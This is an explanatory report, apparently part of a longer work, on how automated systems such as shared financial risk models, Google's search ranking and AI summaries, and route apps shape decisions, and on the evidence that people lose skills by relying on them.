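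The allocation formula shows how a shared model can make investors sell together. Suppose ten funds of $10 billion each use it with an excess return of 5%, volatility of 18% and risk aversion of 3. Together they hold about $51 billion in stocks. After a bad week, the shared model raises its estimate of volatility to 27%, which lowers the recommended allocation to stocks from 51% to 23%. To follow the recommendation, the ten funds have to sell about $29 billion of stocks at once. Their sales push prices down and make them more volatile, so the model may recommend further sales. If the funds used different models, some would sell less or later, and others might buy.

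Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has warned about this feedback since the early 2000s, when the models were ordinary statistics. In "Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk" (2022), he, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann argued that AI could make it worse. Systems trained on similar data will tend to estimate risk similarly and react alike. Severe crises are also rare and differ from one another, so a system has little relevant data from which to learn how to handle one. Such systems may therefore perform well for years, and people may come to trust them and hand them more decisions before a crisis exposes how similarly they react.

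Official bodies take this danger seriously but have found little sign of it yet. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI for core trading and investment. Firms were holding back partly because they thought the systems too unpredictable and hard to interpret to be worth the risk. The committee expected the danger to grow, possibly quickly, as firms adopted more AI. Breeden (2026), a member of the committee, likewise said in her speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She said the Bank was helping to develop simulations to find out which features of AI agents cause herding, and raised the possibility of a switch that would stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a collapse.

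By November the Bank's warnings had become more pointed. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee warned that many AI agents responding to similar information could amplify volatility. The committee was assessing what might happen as use expands and did not find that this had already happened.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, listed market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers among the weaknesses that AI could create. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB considers both particularly hard to monitor because data are limited. The lack of evidence for herding is therefore only mildly reassuring. The FSB (2026) has since put more emphasis on another danger, the effect of the most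 advanced models on cyberattacks.

In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund expected AI to improve risk management and make trading easier, but also to make markets faster and possibly more volatile under stress. Funds run by AI, still a tiny part of the market, replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas typical actively managed funds of the same kind took more than a year.

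Investors who use the same tools do not necessarily behave alike. A pension fund and a heavily indebted hedge fund can see the same estimate of risk on Aladdin, but the pension fund, with payments due in 30 years, can wait out a fall that would force the hedge fund to sell. Investors can also herd without any AI. After war broke out with Iran in 2026, hedge funds with similar strategies cut their net borrowing against UK government bonds by 21%, or £19 billion, according to the Bank of England. The market absorbed the sales. The funds shared a strategy and had a great deal of debt, which is probably a better guide to who will sell in a crisis than the software they use.

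Ordinary savers' automated portfolios may steady the market. An index fund does not have to sell when prices fall unless its investors withdraw money, and a robo-adviser that rebalances portfolios will buy shares after a fall. Language models could have the opposite effect. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares to people who mentioned economic uncertainty. If millions of people worried about the economy asked for advice in the same week, many could be told to sell. The study's simulation took market prices as given, so it cannot show how much this selling would affect the market.

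A shared supplier can also stop working, which would leave its clients unable to trade or see their risks. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that, after outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services in 2026, the Bank said institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software. This danger is easier to establish than herding because it does not depend on how investors would react.

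### Who controls an automated portfolio

The saver sets the broad aim, such as retiring at 65 without taking much risk. Other people turn that aim into a portfolio. The index provider writes the rule the fund follows, and the robo-adviser's staff choose the return estimates and decide how to interpret the saver's answers. If the saver asks a language model instead, the result depends on how the developer trained the model and how she words her question, and both may be unaware of which details affected it.

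Once a saver has chosen an index fund or a robo-adviser, the fund's rule or the adviser's software determines nearly everything that is bought and sold. A chatbot usually only recommends, so the saver still decides, at least formally. If she copies its percentages into her account without checking them, which 38% of the FCA's respondents thought acceptable, the chatbot in effect makes the decision. Index investors also give up some control for a reason unrelated to software. The fund's manager usually votes their shares at company meetings, so a few large firms have considerable influence over companies that their clients ultimately own.

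A saver has far more time to override an automated system's bad choice than a driver or a trading firm. She can usually sell within a day, and holding 10 percentage points too much in stocks does little harm in a week. But she has trouble knowing that something is wrong, because nothing alerts her and even decades of returns may not reveal a poor assumption. Overriding the system can also be a mistake, such as when she sells in a panic just before prices recover.

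An individual investor can fairly easily move to another fund or adviser, though she may owe tax on her gains and pay higher fees. An institution that has built its records, risk limits and reports around a platform such as Aladdin would find it much harder to leave, and would have to keep managing its clients' money during the switch.

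## Web search: ranking and ready-made answers

Someone who clicks on the first result of a web search is letting a program choose for her, as is a saver who copies a chatbot's percentages into her account. The saver knows she is taking advice, but clicking on a result feels less like advice because the other results are still on the page. Search engines now often place an AI summary, an answer written by a language model, above the results, and the user may read it without opening any page.

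### From a query to a list

In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had broken US antitrust law to keep its monopoly in web search. The ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), is also one of the fullest public accounts of how a search engine works, because Google engineers testified. According to the ruling, Google handled 89% of general web searches in the United States in 2020, and 95% of those on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing handled about 6% overall.

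A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a query. A program called a crawler starts with a list of websites, copies their pages, then follows the links and copies those pages too. It keeps returning because pages change, and it visits a national newspaper more often than a site with few readers.

The search engine then builds an index of the copied pages. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists where each word occurs. If "lentil" appears on pages 12, 40 and 77, and "cooker" on pages 40, 77 and 90, the software can immediately identify 40 and 77 as the only pages with both words, without rereading the web for each query.

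The software corrects the spelling of a query, adds synonyms, and narrows the choice of pages in stages. In an illustration shown at the trial, the world has trillions of sources of information and the index covers hundreds of billions. A query retrieves tens of thousands of these, and the software scores several hundred closely to choose the ten or so that the user sees first. A page missing from the index will not normally appear in the results, however good it is.

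### PageRank

Many pages contain the right words but are of little use. Google's founders, then at Stanford University, proposed using links to find the better ones. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), treated a link as a recommendation, which counts for more if it comes from a page that is itself well recommended. A page's score, its PageRank, is

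*PR*(A) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × [*PR*(T₁)/*C*(T₁) + … + *PR*(Tₙ)/*C*(Tₙ)]

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, and *C*(T₁) is the number of links on page T₁. The formula therefore divides each page's score equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor *d*, usually 0.85, limits how much of a score comes from links.

Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With *d* = 0.85, the formula gives

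*PR*(A) = 0.15 + 0.85 × *PR*(C)

*PR*(B) = 0.15 + 0.85 × *PR*(A)/2

*PR*(C) = 0.15 + 0.85 × [*PR*(A)/2 + *PR*(B)]

Each score depends on the others, so the software starts with a guess and applies the formulas repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.73 | 1.22 |
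| Final | 1.16 | 0.64 | 1.19 |

C ranks first because two pages link to it. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores almost twice as much as B because its link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links to nothing else. B's link comes from A, and B gets only half of A's recommendation because A also links to C.

Brin and Page also explained the score by imagining a "random surfer" who clicks on links without any purpose. With *d* = 0.85, she follows a link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a page at random. In the long run she spends 39% of her visits on A, 21% on B and 40% on C, which are the final scores divided by three. (The paper states that all the scores add up to one, but with the formula as printed they add up to the number of pages.)

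PageRank measures a page's standing among people who make web pages, not whether it is true. It also gives website owners a reason to arrange links to themselves, and Brin and Page already noted that some companies specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. Google still uses the method. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which decided what Google must do about its monopoly, calls PageRank a key signal of quality, one of many that go into a page's final score.

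### Learning from clicks

Google also learns from the people who search, recording which result a person clicks, how long she hovers over the others, and how quickly she returns to the list. A system called Navboost stores which pages people chose after each query, using 13 months of these records. An expert for the government calculated that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much.

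People click on the top result partly because it is at the top, so clicks need careful interpretation. Suppose that 30% of users usually click on the first result and 10% on the second, but for one query the figures are 25% and 20%. The second page gets twice as many clicks as its position predicts, and the first gets slightly fewer. A system that allows for position would move the second page up, while one that only counted clicks would leave the order unchanged.

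Memorised clicks don't help with a query that nobody has typed before, so from 2015 Google added more systems that learn general patterns of language. One of them, RankEmbed, can match a query with a relevant page even if they share few words, such as "leaky faucet" and a page about dripping taps. Its training data combine search records with scores that human raters gave to results. The court found in its 2025 opinion that RankEmbed needed only a hundredth of the data used by earlier ranking models and gave better results.

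These systems are harder to understand than the older ones, which is one reason Google has kept both. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, told the court that the company had in no sense turned ranking over to the newer ones. "We still exercise a modicum of control," he said, according to the 2024 opinion. Google's engineers can still change how much each signal counts.

### How far people follow the order

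The order of search results matters more when people rely on it instead of judging each page for themselves. *In Google We Trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people do this by tracking the eyes of 22 college students as they used Google. Some students saw the results in Google's order. For others, the researchers secretly swapped the first two results or reversed the whole first page. The students tended to choose links near the top, even when the descriptions further down were more relevant. Those who saw the worse rankings looked more carefully but found the right answer less often.

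The sample was small, and students in the 2000s may have searched differently from people today. Relying on the ranking is reasonable if it is usually good, since checking every result would take longer than it is worth. It becomes a problem when the ranking is wrong or biased and nothing on the page shows it.

In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested a more serious possibility, that the order of search results can sway voters. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the first four, Americans had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine to read about the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, whom most of them hardly knew. Everyone could open the same pages, but one group saw pages favouring one candidate first, another saw pages favouring the other candidate first, and a control group saw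 a mixture.

In the largest American experiment, with 2,100 people, the number who said they would vote for the favoured candidate rose by about 37%. In the fifth experiment, with 2,150 Indian voters during their country's 2014 general election, the rise was about 11%. These percentages are relative to the candidate's earlier support. If 50 out of 100 people supported the candidate at first, a 37% rise would bring the number to 68 or 69, and an 11% rise to 55 or 56.

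A laboratory effect of this size may not carry over to an election. Participants used one source for a few minutes and stated their preference right afterwards, whereas real voters also hear from friends, parties and television for months. The smaller effect in India fits this objection, because voters there already knew a lot about the candidates. But real voters may search many times, and nobody knows whether the effects would add up or fade.

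Even the Indian figure could matter in a close race. Suppose 10% of the electorate is undecided and evenly split, and all of them see a biased ranking. An 11% rise in support for the favoured candidate would create a lead of 11 points among them, or 1.1 points in the whole electorate. This is an upper estimate, since many undecided voters would not search. The experiments show that a biased ranking can change stated preferences, but they provide no evidence that a search engine has favoured a candidate. A ranking could also be biased unintentionally, for instance if one side's supporters clicked and linked more.

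### Why people stay with Google

Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks more than $26 billion in 2021, mostly to make its search engine the default on their products. According to the 2024 opinion, about half of all general searches in the United States went through defaults covered by such contracts. Another 20% went through Google's browser, Chrome, on devices where users had installed it themselves.

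Many people don't know which search engine they are using. In a 2020 Google study, more than half of US iPhone users were unsure what powered searches in Safari, Apple's browser. In an earlier study, Google secretly changed the search engine on 26 people's iPhones to Bing, and 12 of them did not notice. Google expected to lose 60–80% of its searches on Apple's mobile devices if Apple chose a different default.

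Evidence from Windows computers about the effect of default search engines is mixed. Bing is the default in Edge, the browser that comes with Windows, and handles about 80% of searches made there. Yet Google handles about 80% of all searches on Windows. Most of these go through Chrome, which people have to install themselves, but Google's share was already about 80% when Chrome launched, so Chrome's popularity is not the whole explanation. People who stay with Edge may care less about using Google, so Bing's share of their searches probably overstates the effect of the default.

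An experiment can separate these explanations better. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop computer users. They asked some Google users to choose a search engine from a list, so that no one had to find the setting, and Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Other Google users accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks. Their opinion of it improved, and 33% preferred to keep using it. When the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back.

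The effort of switching therefore seems to explain little of Google's lead on desktop computers. Mistaken beliefs about Bing and inattention explain more. The researchers estimated that Bing's share would rise by 15 percentage points if people had accurate beliefs and nothing obstructed their choice. Google would still be well ahead, so most of its users seem to prefer the search engine itself. The experiment did not cover phones, where Google's share is highest and where the court found defaults harder to change.

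Google can also let its search results get somewhat worse without losing much revenue. In 2020 it tested the effect of making its results worse for about three months. By its own measure, quality fell about twice as much as it would if Google removed Wikipedia from its index. The test was associated with a fall in search revenue of less than 1%. Nayak warned that a larger decline in quality might drive away many more users, but the result suggests that competition did little to guard against small mistakes or neglect by Google.

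### How an AI summary works

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment from patterns in its training data. On its own, it has no information about events after its training ended. It can also produce plausible falsehoods, which engineers call hallucinations.

Search engines reduce both problems through grounding, which means giving the model outside information to base its answer on. Suppose that a week after an election, someone asks who the mayor of her town is. A model trained last year might name the previous mayor. With grounding, the software runs a search and retrieves, say, a local newspaper's report and the council's website. It adds text from these pages to the question and instructs the model to answer from them. The model then writes a sentence or two, usually with links to the pages.

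The answer can still be wrong. The search may retrieve an old page that names the wrong mayor. The model may confuse the winner with another candidate in the report, or add a detail from its training that neither page contains. Ranking still matters because it determines which pages the model reads. For its Gemini models, Google uses a faster search that retrieves fewer pages and, according to the 2025 opinion, ranks them less well than its ordinary search does.

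Google introduced its summaries, AI Overviews, in 2024, and they appear only when its software predicts that they will help. In July 2025 the company said that more than two billion people saw them each month. Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, expected the share of searches with a summary to keep rising. Google has also added AI Mode, in which people can ask longer questions and follow up on the answers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which had more than 100 million daily users by the end of 2024, now search the web in much the same way.

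### What happens to the links

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, recorded how 900 American adults browsed the web in March 2025. Its report, *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, found that about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% without.

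This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the summaries. Google shows them more often for long queries and questions, and someone who wants a single fact might not have clicked on anything even without a summary. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to show summaries for some searches and hide them for otherwise identical ones.

Google gave more favourable evidence in court. Reid testified that US searches had risen by 1.5–2% since AI Overviews began and that people who used them were more satisfied. According to a company document, a page also gets more clicks as a link in a summary than as an ordinary result for the same query. This can be true even if clicks fall overall, because a summary links to only a few pages and appears above the ordinary results. But some Google staff believed that the company's own answers reduced clicks to other websites.

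People who do not click may have ignored the answer or already known it was right, so the lack of a click does not show that they relied on it. But the sources get few clicks, which suggests that people who do act on the answer seldom check it. A list of links at least requires them to choose a page and see who published it.

Fewer clicks also hurt the websites that supply the information. The 2024 opinion cites an analysis which found that specialised sites, such as those for shopping and travel, got 33–88% of their web traffic through general search engines, depending on the subject. If summaries keep readers away, some publishers will earn less and may produce less for later summaries to use. Search engines depend on publishers of reliable pages, much as index funds depend on investors who study companies.

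### How accurate the answers are

The largest test of AI answers about news came from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. Major factual errors, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%.

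Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because it handled sources poorly. This is worrying because a link suggests that the claim can be checked, which makes the answer more persuasive even when the linked page does not support the claim.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since AI answers compete with their own news services. They asked only about news, where facts change quickly, so the error rate is presumably much lower for stable facts such as the boiling point of water. The test covered chatbots rather than the summaries on Google's results page, and companies have replaced the models of mid-2025 with more capable ones. In a smaller test published in February 2025, the BBC had found significant problems in 51% of answers, and its part of the later study showed some improvement. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide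 to today's systems. But better models alone will not remove every error, because some come from the pages the search retrieves.

### What courts and regulators can change

After the 2024 ruling, the US government asked the court to make Google sell Chrome, stop paying for default settings and share a lot of data. The court agreed to only part of this. Under the 2025 opinion, Google may still pay to be the default, but it may not demand exclusivity or tie a payment to keeping its products in place for more than one year. These limits also cover its chatbot, Gemini. The court addressed the judgment's detailed wording in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in December. Both sides appealed early in 2026, which put the terms before a higher court.

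Google must also give qualified competitors one snapshot of information about its index, including page addresses, when Google last visited each page, and how likely each page is to be spam. It must share records of searches and clicks with them at least twice, with protections for users' privacy. The competitors must still copy the pages and build their own ranking systems.

It is uncertain how much sharing search data will help. An OpenAI executive testified that index data would let the company build a better search product faster, but Allcott and colleagues, who analysed Microsoft's search records, expected that sharing clicks and queries would have only a limited effect on market shares.

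The court refused to make Google offer users a choice of search engine or give publishers more say over how it uses their content. It also refused to ban Google from favouring its own services. The remedies are meant to help rivals compete, and they set no rules for how Google ranks pages or how accurate its summaries must be.

The European Union has gone further with its Digital Markets Act, whose obligations have applied to Google Search since March 2024. Google may not rank its own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It must also offer users a choice of search engine on certain devices and share search data with rivals on fair terms. In March 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Google was breaking the ranking rule. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must share its search data and whether AI chatbot companies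 qualify to receive it.

A legislature can therefore set at least one limit on the goals a search company may pursue in its rankings. Enforcing that limit is harder, because officials have to determine whether Google's own service came first because Google favoured it or because users found it more useful. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that users' choice of search engine will have less effect than rules on ranking and data might.

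### Who controls web search

The user chooses what to search for, but the company decides what counts as a good result. Google says that it accepts no payment for ranking a page, but most of its income comes from advertisements, many of them on the same screen as the results. Google's founders, Brin and Page, warned in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would tend to favour advertisers over users. Web authors also affect the ranking through their links, and millions of other searchers through their clicks, although none of them chooses the ranking as a whole.

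Software ranks the pages. With an ordinary list, the user still decides which page to open and what to believe, although the experiments suggest that she usually follows the order. With a summary, the software also selects the facts and puts them into words, and nobody at Google approves each answer before she reads it.

A person using a search engine usually has plenty of time to override it. She can scroll down, reword the query or open the sources without harm from the delay. But it is hard for her to know when to do this, because a list of results does not show what it has left out and a false summary can read as smoothly as a true one. A business that falls from the first page has much less power to respond. It can change its website and wait, but it cannot overrule the ranking, and it may lose customers every day in the meantime.

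A person can switch search engines in a minute or two, and the only drawback is that the results may be a little worse. Society as a whole has fewer alternatives than there are brands. At the time of the 2024 ruling, only Google and Bing maintained full indexes of the web for public use in the United States, while Yahoo and DuckDuckGo took their results from Bing. Google estimated in 2020 that Apple would have to spend about $20 billion to reproduce Google's search infrastructure.

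AI companies are now trying to build their own web indexes. OpenAI aimed to answer 80% of queries from its index, but its head of ChatGPT testified that the remaining 20% are much harder because they need obscure sources. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, thought AI products hadn't replaced Google as Safari's default mainly because they lacked a large enough index. If an AI company succeeds, people will depend less on Google, but they may be even less likely to see the pages behind an answer.

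## What users lose: skill and memory

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task. It increases dependence, because someone who can no longer do the task alone is worse off if the machine fails. People who read an AI summary instead of choosing among web pages get less practice at judging sources. Less practice does not prove that they become worse at it, and the same is true of every task people hand to a machine.

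A correlation between using a tool and lacking a skill does not establish deskilling. If heavy users of route apps navigate poorly, the app may have weakened their skill, or they may have started using it because they often got lost. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign some people to use the tool and others to do without it, preferably for years, and then test everyone without it. Long experiments of this kind are rare, and the more common short ones mostly show what people fail to take in on one occasion, rather than whether they lose an ability.

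### How a route app chooses a path

A route app treats the road network as a graph, a set of points joined by links, and gives each link a weight, which in the simplest version is the expected travel time. Suppose the main road from a driver's home to the station takes 10 minutes. She can also drive 2 minutes to a bridge, 1 minute from there to a roundabout, and 5 minutes on to the station. The software always continues its search from the unexplored place with the shortest travel time from home, so it explores the bridge at 2 minutes, the roundabout at 3 and the station at 8. It can stop there because everything still unexplored is at least 8 minutes away.

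This method, Dijkstra's algorithm, would be slow on a map of a whole continent, so apps prepare the map in advance. *A Survey of Shortest-Path Algorithms* (2017) describes one way to do this, called contraction hierarchies. The software ranks junctions by importance and removes the least important first. If the quickest route between two remaining junctions ran through the removed one, the software adds a shortcut between them with the same total travel time. A later search can skip most side streets and may need to visit only a few hundred junctions.

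Drivers do not always want the quickest route, since they may also care about hills, safety or the state of the road. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google's engineers use the trips people actually make to estimate what penalties to give routes. The software adjusts the penalties until the routes it would choose resemble the ones people took. In a worldwide test, choosing by expected time alone reproduced the driver's exact route on 39% of trips. Adding penalties set by hand raised this to 43%, and the learned penalties raised it to 50%. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some of the routes the software learned from were presumably its own suggestions.

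The driver only has to follow the app's directions, so she no longer has to compare routes or know where the bridge is in relation to the station.

### Finding one's way without the app

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) is the study people cite most often for the harm done by route apps. The researchers tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in two computer mazes. In one, twelve paths led from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw the paths in pairs and had to learn which path in each pair had an object at the end. They could learn where the path lay among the landmarks, or memorise a response such as going left on seeing the pyramids. The researchers then showed the paths in new pairs, so a memorised turn could lead to the wrong path.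 People who had learned the layout made fewer mistakes.

Drivers who had used GPS for more hours in their lives did slightly worse on several measures, such as noticing landmarks and drawing a map of the second maze. The strongest of these correlations was −0.26, so GPS use accounted for at most about 7% of the variation between people (0.26²).

About three years later, 13 of the drivers took a second test. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined more on some measures, with a correlation of −0.52 between hours of use and the change in their map drawing. This is closer to evidence of deskilling because it compares the same people over time. But with only 13 people, one or two unusual results can change a correlation a lot. Of the 22 correlations the researchers calculated between GPS habits and changes in performance, seven were statistically significant.

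Dahmani and Bohbot argued that GPS use probably caused the decline because heavy users rated their own sense of direction no lower than other people rated theirs. If they had turned to GPS to make up for a poor sense of direction, they should have known it was poor. This assumes that people can judge their own ability, which the study gives reason to doubt. Participants who rated their sense of direction highly learned the first maze faster but made more mistakes when the pairs changed. The researchers also warned against strong conclusions.

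Later work has not settled whether using GPS weakens people's navigation skills or whether people who navigate poorly use it more. In *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024), 61 students learned the layout of a virtual campus, and those who reported more dependence on GPS did worse, with a correlation of −0.34. The questionnaire measured how much people feel they need GPS, not how badly they would manage without it. The researchers said they could not tell whether the dependence or the poor navigation came first, and that the two might reinforce each other.

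A much larger study found no link between reliance on GPS and navigation ability. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, had about 820 people in the United States play a phone game that predicts how well people find their way in real places. Players study a map, close it, and then steer a boat to several goals. People who relied more on GPS took routes of about the same length as everyone else. The study had a 98% chance of detecting even a small effect, so a lack of participants is unlikely to explain the result. But the game tests whether people can follow a map they have just seen. That may depend less on the habits GPS replaces than learning a place from scratch does.

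The difference between these two tasks may explain some of the disagreement. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 18 studies. People who used GPS more tended to know their surroundings less well (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). GPS use had no significant link with success in reaching a destination, but many of those tests let people use GPS, so they are weak evidence of how people would manage without it. The reviewers rated about 69% of the studies they examined as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

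Confidence may also explain some of the correlation. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, people who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests. These drivers may have learned to find their way long before they owned a GPS device, so the result may not hold for people who grew up with one.

The evidence that route apps cause a lasting loss of skill is weak, and most of it is correlational. The evidence that people learn less about a particular route when a device guides them is better, because some of it comes from experiments. In a 2008 experiment that Miola and colleagues include, people who walked through a town with GPS were worse at drawing the route and pointing back to the start than people who had first walked it with a guide. But the results are mixed. Of six experiments on knowledge of the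 surroundings, two found that GPS users did worse, two found that they did better in some respect, and two found no difference. In one of the two experiments where GPS users did better, participants could still use the device during the test.

### Remembering facts

The "Google effect" is the tendency not to remember information that one expects to be able to look up. *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) introduced the idea and reported four experiments. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. The half who believed the computer would erase what they typed remembered more than the half who believed it would save it. In another experiment, the computer put each statement in a named folder, and people were better at remembering the folder than the statement.

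The researchers explained this with an older idea, transactive memory, in which people divide up what they need to remember. One partner in a couple may remember birthdays and the other when the car needs a service, and each needs to know only whom to ask. According to Columbia News' *Study Finds That Memory Works Differently in the Age of Google*, Sparrow and her colleagues thought the internet had become a main form of transactive memory.

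Later studies have cast doubt on another of the four experiments. After hard trivia questions, participants took longer to name the colour of words such as "Google", and the researchers inferred that the questions had made people think of computers. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*, and this was one of those they could not reproduce. A further attempt was published in 2020 as *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*.

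These failures concern whether people think of computers when they don't know something. They do not directly test whether people remember less of what a computer has saved, for which there is better evidence. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information, but only if they had reason to trust that the saving worked. In *Digital amnesia*, people who took screenshots of artworks were substantially worse at recognising them later than people who had only looked at them.

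Because the researchers decided who saved what, these experiments can show that expecting to find information again causes people to put less of it into memory. They don't show that years of searching weaken memory itself, and the review *Smartphones and Cognition* found little evidence that mobile devices have lasting effects on memory.

The effect is also not limited to search engines. The British Psychological Society pointed out that Sparrow's study did not involve the internet, and that people might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. The worry is very old. *The cost of saving* cites Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will weaken memory.

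### Judging what one knows

Forgetting a fact does little harm if a person knows she has forgotten it and looks it up. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching online can make people less aware of the limits of their knowledge. They asked one group to look up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and another to answer the same questions without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain other subjects, such as the weather, without help. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, although nothing they had looked up would have helped them with the new questions.

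The paper's nine experiments ruled out several simpler explanations. The effect remained when both groups saw the same text and only one group had searched for it, so it did not come from the searchers reading more. It also remained when the search produced no useful answer. When the researchers asked which brain scans would look most like their own brain while answering, the searchers chose more active ones, so they were not simply counting what they could find online as something they knew.

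This is evidence that searching causes the inflated confidence, since the researchers assigned people to search or not. But people gave their ratings a few minutes later, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts or whether it grows with years of searching.

Even a temporary effect could matter for control, because a person will override a search engine only if she suspects something is wrong. If searching makes her think she already understands the subject, she is less likely to check. The investors in the FCA's survey who wrongly believed that chatbot advice was regulated similarly thought they were safer than they were.

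### Learning about a subject

An AI summary spares people the work of reading several pages and combining their information. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) tested whether people learn less as a result. In seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, people learned about an everyday subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a language model or ordinary web links. They then wrote advice on it for someone else.

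The people who had used a language model felt that they had learned less and put less of themselves into the advice. Their advice was shorter and more like that of others in their group. Readers, who did not know how the writer had learned about the subject, were less willing to follow it. The difference remained when the researchers gave both groups the same basic facts, so it did not arise only because the model had left something out. People still felt they had learned less when the model's answers included links. This fits the Pew Research Center's finding that people hardly ever click on the links in Google's summaries.

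These experiments are good evidence that reading a summary causes shallower learning on that occasion. They measured what people wrote soon afterwards, so they cannot show whether reading summaries for years makes someone worse at weighing sources. Shallow learning is often all a person wants. Someone who only needs to know when to sow carrots loses nothing by skipping five pages about gardening, and she saves time. The loss is greater for someone who must apply the knowledge to a case the summary did not cover.

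### Driving and investing

There is very little direct evidence that people have lost the ability to drive or invest. Bainbridge's argument about unused skills gives a reason to expect drivers to lose theirs, but research on partial automation has mostly measured attention, and most owners of cars with it still get plenty of practice driving by hand. To find out whether years of heavier use make them worse drivers, researchers would have to test their manual driving at the start and again later, then compare the change with that of similar drivers who never used the automation.

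A young person in a city with cheap driverless taxis may never learn to drive. If the service stopped, she would be in the same position as someone who had learned to drive and then lost the skill.

It is often unclear whether investors had any skill to lose. In the Indian study of robo-advice, the clients who gained most were those who had diversified least on their own. A saver who hands her portfolio to a robo-adviser may give up a bad habit as well as practice at investing. But she may also stop following what she owns, and then struggle to judge whether to move her money if the provider raises its fees or changes its method. Nobody seems to have tested whether long-term clients of robo-advisers make worse choices than other people when they have to invest alone.

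### Pilots and colonoscopists

The nearest field evidence comes from professionals who were used to automation and then had to work without it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

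The pilots who did worse on these mental tasks also tended to let their thoughts wander more while the automation was on. This suggests that following the task mentally matters more than keeping one's hands on the controls. If the same is true of cars, a driver who uses lane centring may still steer well in ten years but be slower to notice a hazard. That is only an analogy, though. The study had a small sample of sixteen pilots and no record of how well they flew before they began to use automation. Pilots also have long training and regular tests, whereas most drivers take one test in their lives.

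*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) did measure the performance of doctors, in Poland, before they started using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but doctors continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after.

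| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |

Doctors working without AI therefore found an adenoma in 6 fewer patients out of every 100. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. If AI caused the fall, a few months of working with it made experts noticeably worse at a task that affects whether patients get cancer.

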